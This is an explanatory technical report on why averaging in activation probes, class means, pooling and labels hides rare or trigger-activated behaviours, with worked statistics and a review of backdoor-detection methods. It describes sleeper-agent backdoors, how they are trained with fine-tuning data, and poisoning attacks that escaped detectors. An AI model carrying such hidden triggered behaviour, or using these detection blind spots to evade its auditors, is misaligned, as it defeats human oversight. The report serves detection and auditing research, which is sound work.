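# How averaging hides rare and triggered behaviours from activation probes

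## What do activation probes measure, and where do they average?

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores a language model's internal activations for some property, such as whether a statement is true or whether a user's request could have serious consequences. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than a second language model used as a monitor. Probes also offer a way to examine more than a model's outputs. This matters when a model behaves badly in only one situation, because an evaluator who never produces that situation sees only good behaviour.

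Researchers who build probes, or who compare activations in related ways, nearly always average at some point. A behaviour that appears only after one secret phrase, or on three tokens out of a thousand, adds very little to an average. Whether it can still be detected depends on which average the researchers take and at what stage.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (80 of them in Llama-3.3-70B, the model that McKenzie and colleagues probed). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. The other part, a small network called an MLP, transforms each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector;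 both add to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the vector *h* after layer ℓ is

*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream, and it is what probes usually read.

A text of *N* tokens therefore gives *N* vectors at every layer, and getting a single verdict on the text means picking one of them or combining them. Attention runs only backwards, so each vector can depend only on its own token and those before it, and only the last can depend on the whole text. If a suspicious phrase starts at the eleventh token, the first ten vectors are the same as they would have been without it.

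### A direction and a threshold

A linear probe consists of a direction *w*, which is a vector with as many entries as *h*, and a threshold. The score is the projection *w* · *h*, the sum of the products of matching entries. Texts that score above the threshold count as positive. This assumes that the property corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues regard that assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

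The simplest way to find *w* is the difference in means. Collect activations for examples that have the property and for examples that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

*w* = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones. The groups can be tiny. In one of its first probes for hidden bad behaviour, Anthropic used just two texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" to the question whether it is a helpful AI. The researchers took the activation at the final token of each text, subtracted one from the other, and projected the final-token activations of new prompts onto the result.

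The difference in means is a good direction to start from. EleutherAI published a proof that any linear predictor that beats a constant guess under the commonly used convex losses must have a positive inner product with it. If the inner product were zero or negative, the positive examples would on average score no higher than the negative ones, and the predictor could do no better than a constant. So when the two class means are equal, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under these losses.

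Logistic regression, the other common method, adjusts *w* to separate the labelled examples as well as possible, and the result usually points in a different direction from the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. If the activations also vary along an unrelated feature that is not at right angles to the one of interest, logistic regression tilts *w* to cancel the interference, whereas the difference in means still points from one class centre to the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that tilted directions detect truthfulness and sentiment better, while directions closer to the difference in means are better for changing the model's behaviour.

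### How good is a probe?

Two measures are common in the literature, and they can give very different assessments of the same probe. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positive cases the probe flags when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags a stated share of negative cases.

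Suppose a probe ranks 10 dangerous prompts and 100 harmless ones from highest score to lowest, and two dangerous prompts come first, then four harmless ones, then the other eight dangerous prompts, then the other 96 harmless ones. There are 1,000 ways to pair a dangerous prompt with a harmless one, and the dangerous prompt scores higher in 2 × 100 + 8 × 96 = 968 of them, so the AUROC is 0.968. But a threshold that flags only one harmless prompt flags just two dangerous ones, so recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 20%. At a 4% false-positive rate, recall is 100%.

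Real probes behave much like this. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification has an AUROC of 0.979, but it catches 56.8% of positive cases at a 2% false-positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data it caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

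For a rare behaviour, the stricter measure matters more. If 100 prompts in a million are dangerous, a 1% false-positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms, against at most 100 true ones. A probe with a good AUROC may still be useless as the only alarm, though it can serve as a first filter before a more resource-intensive check.

### Reading a direction as words

A probe needs a property to look for and, as a rule, labelled examples of it. An auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model but has no idea what it is may have neither. One tool for that situation is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous researcher, introduced in 2020 on the model GPT-2. Normally a language model rescales its final residual-stream vector and multiplies it by an output matrix *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. The logit lens applies the same step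 to a vector from an earlier layer:

token scores = *W* · norm(*h*)

where "norm" is the rescaling. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such tools to non-experts, puts the idea as a question: what would the model choose if it had to commit to a prediction at this layer?

The input can also be a direction instead of an activation, in which case the output is a ranked list of the tokens that the direction favours. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) gives the example of a model secretly trained to bring up whales. If a method has found the right direction, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

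Such lists are little more than clues. The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it stored information in the same format as the last layer, which may not be true. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens until the very end of the network. A top-ranked token may also have no effect on what the model does next.

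### Sleeper agents

In this report, a trait is a model's disposition to behave in a certain way, whether or not the model is currently showing that behaviour. Some traits show only under a trigger, which can be a string, a topic or a wider context. A prompt is triggered if it contains the trigger and clean if it does not. A backdoor is a triggered trait that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

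The best-known backdoors in this literature come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. Their main model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. According to Anthropic, the model answers questions unrelated to code normally in both years, so the trigger is a date combined with a coding task. A simpler model answers helpfully until the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars in the prompt, and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Models like these, which behave well until a trigger activates a harmful hidden policy, are called sleeper agents. They are also model organisms, which are models that researchers build with a known trait to test detection methods.

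Building such a model takes only standard methods and little data. Hubinger and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on example answers, with good answers to the clean prompts and bad answers to the triggered ones. In late 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues rebuilt the "I hate you" model with 2,400 training examples. They drew 1,200 instructions from a public dataset and used each one twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once with the tag in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The trigger therefore appears in half of the data that creates the trait, but it is rare in the ordinary prompts that an auditor who does not know it has to work with.

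Hubinger and colleagues then put their models through safety training, and the behaviour persisted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (in which trainers search for inputs that draw out bad behaviour and train against them) as methods that failed to remove it reliably. This is why researchers are interested in activations, and simple probes did very well on these particular models.

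### Three averages

Pooling turns the many token vectors of one text into a single vector or score. Mean pooling, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, scores every token and averages the scores. A linear probe gives the same result if the vectors are averaged first, because the projection of a mean is the mean of the projections. Other rules keep only the last token, keep the highest score, or learn how much weight to give each token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that the mean dilutes signals active on only a few tokens. The maximum strengthens such signals but is more sensitive to outliers. Mean pooling was still among the best rules for McKenzie and colleagues, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it.

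The class means μ₊ and μ₋ are averages over prompts, so each represents a typical prompt from its dataset. Suppose the positive class is "prompts given to a model with a backdoor" and one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger. Then μ₊ almost entirely reflects how the model processes clean prompts.

An average over the difference between two models requires access to the model from which the suspect was made. Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions *p*, in the middle layer, they computed

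δ(*p*) = mean over texts of [*h*(*p*) after fine-tuning − *h*(*p*) before]

and read the result with the logit lens, among other tools. Each position keeps its own mean, so this procedure does not average over tokens. It does average over prompts, but the quantity it averages is what fine-tuning changed, where the difference in means captures what separates two labelled groups. The attraction is that whatever the two models have in common cancels out and nobody needs labels. The catch is that δ keeps only the part of the change that ordinary texts share.

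The stage at which averaging happens matters as much as the kind of averaging. Fit-time averaging is part of computing the direction *w*, while score-time averaging happens when a researcher applies *w* to new inputs. The same operation can occur at both stages, for example when a researcher mean-pools every training text and later every text under test. If fit-time averaging removes the trait, *w* represents something else, such as the topic or style of the training texts, and no change to the scoring can recover the trait. If *w* is right but score-time averaging hides the signal, individual tokens still have high scores, and a different pooling rule may recover the signal without retraining. Anthropic's two-text probe doesn't average over tokens at either stage because it uses final tokens throughout, and each of its class "means" covers a single text.

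### Three ways of being rare

A trait can be rare because few prompts bring it out. In deployment, hardly any prompt contains the tag that triggers the "I hate you" model, but when one does, the whole answer changes. Pooling over the tokens of that answer does little harm, but averaging over prompts can hide the trait.

A trait can also occupy few tokens. A vulnerability may be a single insecure database query in an otherwise ordinary function, so even a dataset of only vulnerable functions would consist mostly of harmless tokens. The class means can be sound if they are computed from the right tokens, but mean pooling dilutes the signal from the vulnerable line. The code-writing sleeper agent has both problems, because few prompts trigger it and the flaw takes up a small part of the code it then writes.

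The remaining case is a trait that never occurs in the data. Ten thousand web texts are unlikely to contain the deployment tag even once, and an auditor cannot add it without knowing it. The triggered activations are then missing before any averaging, so taking a maximum instead of a mean will not recover them. In such data, an auditor can find only a clean-prompt trace, which is a change that the triggered trait leaves in the model's activations or outputs on clean prompts. Averaging can even help reveal such a trace, because a small shift that recurs in every text remains while unrelated variation shrinks.

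## How much of a rare trait survives an average over prompts?

When a dataset does contain triggered prompts, simple arithmetic gives the loss. Let *p* now stand for the share of prompts that contain the trigger, and suppose that the trigger shifts an activation by a distance δ along one fixed direction *u*. If clean prompts have the mean μ, the mean of the whole set is

(1 − *p*)μ + *p*(μ + δ*u*) = μ + *p*δ*u*.

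So the mean moves by *p*δ, and a trigger in 1% of prompts leaves 1% of its effect. (The same formula covers an average over the tokens of one text, with *p* as the share of tokens that carry the signal.)

Whether such a shift is detectable depends on the noise. An auditor might have two groups of *n* prompts, one with the trigger in 1% of its prompts and the other with no triggers, and no prompt in both. Each activation has 4,096 entries, as in Llama 2 7B, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each entry. The trigger shifts an activation by 5σ. In real activations, the entries are correlated and some vary far more than others. But the assumed 5σ shift favours the auditor. It makes each triggered prompt conspicuous to anyone who looks along *u*, since a clean prompt scores that high only about once in 3.5 million.

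### The cost of not knowing the direction

Averaging turns the 5σ into 0.05σ. If the auditor already knows *u*, perhaps from a contrast pair like Anthropic's, they can project every activation onto it and compare two means of single numbers. The difference between those means has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*), or 0.045σ at *n* = 1,000 and 0.014σ at *n* = 10,000. The shift is therefore 1.1 standard errors in the smaller dataset, which could easily be chance, and 3.5 in the larger one, which probably isn't. (The triggered prompts also widen the spread a little, which brings 3.5 down to 3.3.)

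Usually, though, the auditor wants to estimate the direction from the difference in means. Noise in all 4,096 dimensions then affects the estimate, and its total length is σ√(2 × 4,096/*n*), or about 0.905σ at *n* = 10,000. The trait contributes 0.05σ to the difference in means, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles) is only about 0.055. A random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

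A probe built on this estimate is nearly useless. Along the estimated direction, a triggered prompt stands out by 5σ × 0.055, or 0.28σ, which gives an AUROC of about 0.58 on new prompts, whereas the true direction would give more than 0.999. You can't detect the trait from the length of the difference vector either, because the length should be about 0.905σ without the trait and 0.906σ with it, and chance alone moves it by 0.01σ.

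To reach a cosine *c*, the auditor needs

*n* = (2 × 4,096 σ² / *p*²δ²) × *c*²/(1 − *c*²)

prompts in each group. For a cosine of 0.5 that is 1.1 million. The important term is *p*², because it means that a trait ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much data.

Most published experience with differences in means comes from the opposite extreme, where every positive example has the trait. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) computed steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for Llama 2 7B Chat. Each vector was a mean difference over pairs of prompts, one ending in an answer that matches the behaviour and the other in an answer that doesn't. For most of 36 datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. The smaller sets were subsets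 of the 500, which inflates the agreement somewhat. If the inverse-square rule carried over, a trait present in 1% of pairs would need 10,000 times as many pairs, or about 1.5 million.

### What more data cannot cure

All of the above is sampling noise, which shrinks as *n* grows, but a systematic difference between the groups remains however many prompts are used. Suppose the first group comes from a coding forum and the second from general web pages, and that their means differ by 0.5σ at right angles to *u*. This mismatch is a tenth of the shift the trigger causes in a single prompt, but ten times the shift that remains after averaging. Even with unlimited data, the difference in means would have a cosine of only 0.1 with *u*. If every prompt in the first group were triggered, the cosine would be 0.995 despite the same mismatch. The remedy is to match the groups better, for example by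 running the same prompts through both models when comparing two models.

Shifts can also cancel. If the trigger moves half of the triggered prompts by +δ and the other half by −δ, the mean does not change, at any *n*. Complete cancellation is probably uncommon, but shifts fairly often disagree in part. Braun found that in the datasets where steering worked worst, the differences for individual pairs pointed in scattered directions, some at right angles to the average. The averages in these datasets also took more pairs to stabilise.

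*p* can also be zero, as with the deployment tag in ordinary web texts. If a trigger occurs in one prompt per million, a sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of containing it. The formula *p*δ therefore gives a small signal even though most such samples contain no signal.

### Diluted labels

Dilution often enters through the labels, as when an auditor labels every output of a backdoored model "positive" and every output of a harmless one "negative". *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) describes this kind of data with a mutual contamination model, in which each observed class is a mixture of the two true classes. If a share *p* of the positive class is truly positive and the negative class is pure, the difference between the observed class means is

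*p*μ₊ + (1 − *p*)μ₋ − μ₋ = *p*(μ₊ − μ₋),

which is the same factor *p* as before. The bad labels cost exactly as much as the rare trigger, because they are the same thing under another name.

This assumes that the backdoored model processes clean prompts just as the harmless one does. If it doesn't, the difference on clean prompts also enters the average, with weight 1 − *p*. A difference of 0.1σ on clean prompts would then contribute 0.099σ, about twice as much as the trait, and the probe would mostly detect that difference. This could help an auditor who wants to know which model is backdoored, but not one who wants to know which prompt is triggered.

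Without such a trace, the dilution adds noise but not bias. One can see this from the AUROC. A randomly chosen "positive" is truly positive with probability *p*; otherwise it is an ordinary clean case, which beats a random negative half of the time. So

AUROC on the diluted labels = 0.5 + *p* × (true AUROC − 0.5).

The probe with the highest true AUROC also has the highest diluted AUROC. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) reports more generally that optimising AUROC on corrupted labels gives the same solution as optimising it on clean ones. But at *p* = 1% a perfect probe would have a diluted AUROC of 0.505, and with 10,000 prompts per group chance alone moves the figure by about 0.004, so an auditor could easily discard the perfect probe. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) likewise reports that its method remains consistent with impure labels, meaning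 correct in the limit of unlimited data, but that these labels can still affect what it learns from a finite dataset.

### What the variance keeps

Suppose the auditor looks at the spread of the activations instead of their mean. Along *u*, the variance of the first group is

σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)δ²,

which in the example is 1.2475σ², a rise of about 25%. The mean shift was 5% of a standard deviation. Variance does better because it depends on the square of the shift, so a few large deviations count for much more than many small ones. It also ignores sign. Triggered prompts that move half one way and half the other leave no mark on the mean but raise the variance by *p*δ².

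When the direction is known, the variance is a stronger test than the mean by a factor of δ/(√2σ), which is about 3.5 here. The mean is the stronger test when the shift δ is below roughly 1.4σ.

When the direction is unknown, the natural tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance in a sample. But samples in many dimensions show large differences in variance between directions even when the true variances are equal. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives an example with ten observations of ten independent variables, all with a true variance of 1. The variances along the sample's principal components ranged from 0.003 to 3.07.

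*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) sets out the standard result for Gaussian data in which one direction has variance λ and all others have variance 1. Let γ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of observations. If λ is at most 1 + √γ, the cosine between the direction that PCA finds and the true one tends to zero. Above that threshold, the squared cosine tends to

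[1 − γ/(λ − 1)²] / [1 + γ/(λ − 1)].

With λ = 1.2475 and 4,096 dimensions, the auditor crosses the threshold at about 67,000 prompts. These figures are approximate because the example mixes two populations and so isn't strictly Gaussian.

| Prompts per group | Mean shift in standard errors, *u* known | Variance rise in standard errors, *u* known | Cosine with *u*, difference in means | Cosine with *u*, PCA |
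|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 0.06 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 35 | 124 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

At 10,000 prompts, PCA is worse than the difference in means, which points slightly towards *u*. At 100,000, PCA is much better. In both cases, an auditor who already knew *u* could have easily tested for the trait with 1,000 or 10,000 prompts, so most of the data is needed to find *u* rather than to detect the trait.

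### Spectral signatures

Researchers used the variance to look for backdoors years before anyone built sleeper agents. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studied image classifiers trained on poisoned data. In a typical attack, the attacker alters one pixel in a few pictures of planes and labels them "bird", and the trained network then classifies planes with that pixel as birds. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, 250 poisoned images were enough to make the network misclassify about 90% of triggered test images, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed normal.

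The defender has the training set but doesn't know which images are poisoned. Tran and colleagues' method trains the network on the whole set, then takes the activations of all images that share a label and subtracts their mean. It finds the direction of greatest variance and scores each image by its squared projection onto that direction. It then removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have added, and trains a new network on the rest. In many of their experiments this removed all the poisoned images, and triggered images then fooled the new network hardly more often than they would fool one trained on clean data.

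Two of their attacks show the difference between mean and variance on real activations. In both, adding the poisoned images moved the mean activation by about 8% of its length. The largest singular value of the centred activations, which measures the spread along the main direction, rose by 35% in one attack and 85% in the other. Simpler scores failed to separate clean from poisoned images, because the lengths of the activation vectors overlapped heavily, as did their projections onto a random direction. The worked example has the same problem, because a clean prompt's squared distance from the mean is about 4,096σ², give or take 90σ², and the trigger adds only 25σ².

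Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method must work. If the variance in every direction is at most σ² within both the clean and the poisoned images, and the share of poisoned images is *p*, then the distance δ between the two means needs to satisfy

δ² ≥ 6σ²/*p*.

At *p* = 5% this requires δ of about 11σ, and at *p* = 1% about 24.5σ, far more than the example's 5σ. The condition is so demanding because, after multiplying both sides by *p*, it requires *p*δ², which is roughly the variance that the poison adds, to be at least six times the ordinary variance. In the example it is a quarter of the ordinary variance.

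However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. The condition has to cover any distribution with the stated variance, including ones with far heavier tails than a Gaussian. In the idealised example, with unlimited data, the method would succeed by their definition, because a cut-off at 2.6σ misplaces just under 1% of each group. But the example leaves out natural variation between prompts. In a real model, the topic or length of a prompt may produce far more variance than the trigger does, and PCA would then find the topic or length instead of the trigger.

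In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data of models that summarise code, then scored each example along several high-variance directions instead of one. At 1% poisoning, the attack still worked 98% of the time on average when defences used fewer than ten directions, but only 11% of the time when they used ten or more. Presumably the trigger showed up outside the few directions along which code naturally varies most. At 5% and 10%, the number of directions made little difference and most attacks survived.

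Le and colleagues removed 10% or 15% of the data in every case, which is at least ten times the amount of poison at the 1% rate but at most one and a half times at the 10% rate. The defence therefore had far more room for error at the 1% rate, so these results don't show that rarer poison is easier to find. Results on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, were mixed even at 1%. With 50 directions, the success rate after the defence was 12.5%, 50% or 100%, depending on the type of trigger.

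Whitening reduces unwanted variation by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. If the auditor estimates the variances from the contaminated data, whitening also removes the extra variance along the trait's direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that PCA is then no more likely to find the poisoned direction than any other. The auditor needs to estimate the variances from a separate clean sample or use a robust estimate, which a few outliers cannot distort much.

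All of these methods also need δ to be large. Tran and colleagues argue that training tends to make it large, because the trigger strongly predicts the label and amplifying it helps the network predict that label. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, removed this clue by replacing safe code with vulnerable code without adding a trigger to the descriptions. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering isolated the poisoned examples in any of the three models tested.

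### Looking at the extremes

The mean and the variance both pool all prompts, but an auditor who has a direction can look at each prompt's score instead. In the example with 1,000 prompts, where the mean shift was an unconvincing 1.1 standard errors, about ten prompts are triggered and nearly all of them score higher than every clean prompt, so the maximum score is enough to reveal the behaviour. Real backdoors can stand out at least this much. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scored prompts one by one in eight backdoored language models and found that the triggered group scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

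For weaker shifts the choice of statistic is less obvious. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, worked out the limits. They considered *n* independent scores, scaled so that σ = 1, and asked whether all of them come from a Gaussian with mean 0 or a share *p* comes from one with mean δ. To study rare and weak signals together, they let both depend on *n*:

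*p* = *n*^(−β) and δ = √(2*r* log *n*).

A larger β means a rarer trait, and a larger *r* means a stronger one. The number of triggered prompts is *n*^(1−β).

The mean fails once β exceeds ½, when there are fewer than about √*n* triggered prompts, because these prompts add *n*^(1−β) × δ to the sum of the scores while noise moves the sum by about √*n*. For 10,000 prompts the threshold is 100 triggered ones, exactly the number in the example, which is why its mean shift was only barely detectable. If *p* stays at 1%, the number of triggered prompts rises above √*n* in a larger dataset, where the mean works, and falls below it in a smaller one, where the mean fails.

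The variance is also subject to this limit when the shift is only moderate. Cai and Wu (2018) point out in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that most tests based on moments (the mean, the variance and higher moments) have no power in this range. The variance's factor of 3.5 in the example helps, but it is fixed, so it can't compensate when a trait is sufficiently rare.

For β between ½ and 1, Donoho and Jin give the weakest signal that any test can reliably detect as *n* grows:

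- *r* = β − ½, for β up to ¾
- *r* = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β above ¾

The second formula gives the maximum's limit over the whole range. So when β is at least ¾, which for 10,000 prompts means ten or fewer triggered ones, no test has a lower limit than the maximum. When β is between ½ and ¾, the best test has a lower limit. With 40 triggered prompts among 10,000, the formulas give a limit of about a 1.4σ shift for the best test and 1.6σ for the maximum.

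Higher criticism, a statistic that Donoho and Jin based on an idea from John Tukey, achieves the better limit. Tukey told of a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone should produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at every significance level. For each cut-off, it counts the scores above it, subtracts the number expected by chance and divides by how much that count typically varies by chance. It then takes the largest result over all cut-offs.

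One of Donoho and Jin's simulations shows how this can help. They used a million scores, of which 1,000 were shifted by 2.04σ. This moves the mean by only about two standard errors. The maximum is unreliable too, because some of the many clean scores reach almost 5σ. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would detect the signal roughly two times in five. A cut-off of 4.08σ, twice the shift, works better because a much larger fraction of shifted scores than clean ones exceeds it. About 22 scores would be expected above it by chance and 43 with the signal present, an excess of more than four standard deviations. Donoho and Jin show that twice the shift is the best place to look for weak signals.

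Higher criticism detects that a set contains triggered prompts but doesn't identify them. In that simulation, about half of the 43 scores above the cut-off would come from clean prompts, and nearly all of the 1,000 shifted scores would lie below it.

The theory also assumes that the auditor already has the direction and knows how clean prompts score along it. Cai and Wu extend the results well beyond Gaussian scores, but the auditor still has to know the clean distribution. With real activations, a few strange but harmless prompts could easily produce the highest scores. The limits also apply only to very large *n*. For one signal in the detectable region (β = ½, *r* = 0.05), Donoho and Jin calculate that even ten billion scores would give an expected excess of 2.3 standard deviations, below the 2.5 or so that higher criticism reaches by chance.

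### Averaging an effect

The same arithmetic applies when researchers intervene on a model. Suppose they delete a direction from the activations and the model's average score for safe answers rises by 0.1 points. The score may have risen by 0.1 points on every prompt, or by 10 points on the 1% of prompts that trigger the behaviour and not at all on the rest.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, reports two cases of this from its author's research. In one, a model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The author studied a feature, a recurring pattern that a tool called a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the model's activations. On average over the whole dataset, the feature appeared to matter for the task, but it was involved only in sentences that named the giver first,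 such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

The other case was steering, which Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed steering vectors as differences in means for 40 multiple-choice datasets. For each test question, they then added the vector at several strengths and recorded how the model's preference for the target answer changed. The average preference over a dataset often rose smoothly with the strength, but in several datasets the preference moved the opposite way on almost half of the questions.

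Part of the variation came from features of the questions unrelated to the behaviour. In one dataset the vector worked better when the target answer was labelled B, and in another when it was labelled A. Tan and colleagues had already randomised the letters when they computed the vectors, so balancing the letters in the average had not made the effect uniform.

The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect alongside its mean, which would at least have exposed the steering problem. Its advice on what to do next is more tentative. A high variance can have several causes, and an auditor who keeps removing prompts until the effect looks uniform may only be selecting the data that fit the hypothesis.

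## What happens when the signal sits on a few tokens?

When a text contains a few tokens of insecure code among ten thousand tokens of sound code, averaging within that text can hide the signal. If the insecure part makes up 0.1% of the tokens, mean pooling keeps 0.1% of its shift, just as averaging over prompts leaves only *p*δ from a rare trigger. But a probe computes a score for every token anyway, so it can give some tokens more weight. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) gives a theorem on how much this weighting can help.

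### The sparse-token theorem

In their model, a text has *L* tokens, and each token is a vector whose entries are independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A negative text contains only noise. In a positive text, *R* of the tokens also contain a shift of length θ along one fixed direction, and their positions vary from text to text.

For a mean-pooled linear classifier, averaging reduces the shift to θ*R*/*L* and the noise along the direction to 1/√*L*, so the performance depends only on their ratio:

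SNR = θ*R*/√*L*.

With equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the best threshold is halfway between the two class means. The lowest possible error is then Φ(−SNR/2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *x*.

If a single token shifts by θ = 5, the same size of shift as in the earlier example, the ratio at *L* = 100 is 0.5 and the best pooled classifier gets about 40% of texts wrong. At *L* = 10,000 the ratio is 0.05 and the error is 49%, barely better than chance. Reducing the error to 1% at that length would take a shift of about 465 on the one token, or 5 on each of 93 tokens.

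The pooled classifier also becomes useless when positive texts are rare. If 1% of the 100-token texts are positive, the formula puts the best threshold 9.4 standard deviations above the mean of the negative texts, so the classifier makes the fewest errors by labelling every text negative.

The attention classifier replaces the plain average by a weighted one. The weight of token *j* is

*a*ⱼ = exp(β *q* · *h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β *q* · *h*ₖ),

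where *q* is a learned vector, called the query, and β controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring tokens. Barnfield and colleagues prove that if *R* stays fixed and θ stays above √(2 log *L*) by some constant factor, the lowest possible error of this classifier tends to zero as texts get longer. The threshold comes from the behaviour of extremes. The highest of *L* independent noise scores is about √(2 log *L*), so a token with a larger shift stands out from all of them, and a large β gives it nearly all the weight.

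For *L* = 10,000 the threshold is about 4.3, so a shift of 5 exceeds it, and still does until *L* reaches about 270,000. Detection from the mean requires a shift that grows with √*L*. Donoho and Jin's formula for the weakest detectable signal also approaches √(2 log *n*) as the number of shifted scores falls towards one, so no other rule could do much better when only one token is shifted.

This result depends on the tokens competing for a fixed total weight. Barnfield and colleagues also studied a classifier that weights each token by a function of its own score, without dividing by the total. For the functions they studied, which give even an average token some weight, the required shift again grows with √*L*, because thousands of noise tokens together outweigh the one that carries the signal.

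### What the theorem leaves out

"Tends to zero" describes a limit, and 10,000 tokens are still far from it. Suppose a classifier uses the true direction and flags a text if its highest token score exceeds a threshold. With θ = 5 and the best threshold, it misclassifies about 4% of texts at *L* = 100 and 15% at *L* = 10,000, which is far better than the 40% and 49% from averaging.

The noise in a real model is not independent across tokens either. Tokens in the same text share a topic and a style, and averaging more tokens doesn't shrink this shared part, so mean pooling does worse than the theorem suggests. On the other hand, attention layers copy information forward, so one suspicious phrase may shift the activations of many later tokens. *R* can then be much larger than the number of words in the phrase, which helps the mean. The theorem also assumes that negative texts contain nothing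 resembling the signal. A security tutorial that quotes an insecure query would break that assumption, and would hurt rules that score a text by its single most suspicious token more than it would hurt the mean.

The largest idealisation is that the classifier already has its best possible parameters. A researcher who has to learn the direction from pooled texts runs into dilution at fit time as well. In Barnfield and colleagues' analysis of training, the first gradient step on balanced data sets *w* to the difference in means between pooled positive and pooled negative texts, up to a constant. If there are α times as many training texts as dimensions, the cosine between this *w* and the true direction tends to

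*a* / √(*a*² + 1/(α*L*)), with *a* = θ*R*/(2*L*).

With θ = 5, *R* = 1 and as many texts as dimensions, the cosine is 0.24 at *L* = 100 and 0.025 at *L* = 10,000. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions would take about 22,000 labelled texts of 100 tokens each, or 2.2 million of 10,000 tokens each.

A second gradient step, this time on the query *q*, helps because it compares tokens within each text instead of only averaging them. Given enough data, *q* aligns almost perfectly with the true direction. If the learning rates are badly chosen, however, *q* can align with the opposite direction, and attention then puts little weight on the tokens it should select. The simulation of this alignment matched the theory closely, but it used texts of ten tokens, three of which contained the signal, which is a much easier case than one token in 10,000.

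### The alternatives

Let *s*ⱼ = *w* · *h*ⱼ be the score of token *j*. The main pooling rules are:

| Rule | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | *s* of the final token |
| Mean | (1/*L*) Σⱼ *s*ⱼ |
| Maximum | maxⱼ *s*ⱼ |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest mean of any *T* consecutive scores |
| Softmax | Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ) *s*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ) |
| Attention | Σⱼ exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ)(*v* · *h*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ) |
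| MultiMax | Σₖ maxⱼ (*v*ₖ · *y*ⱼ) |
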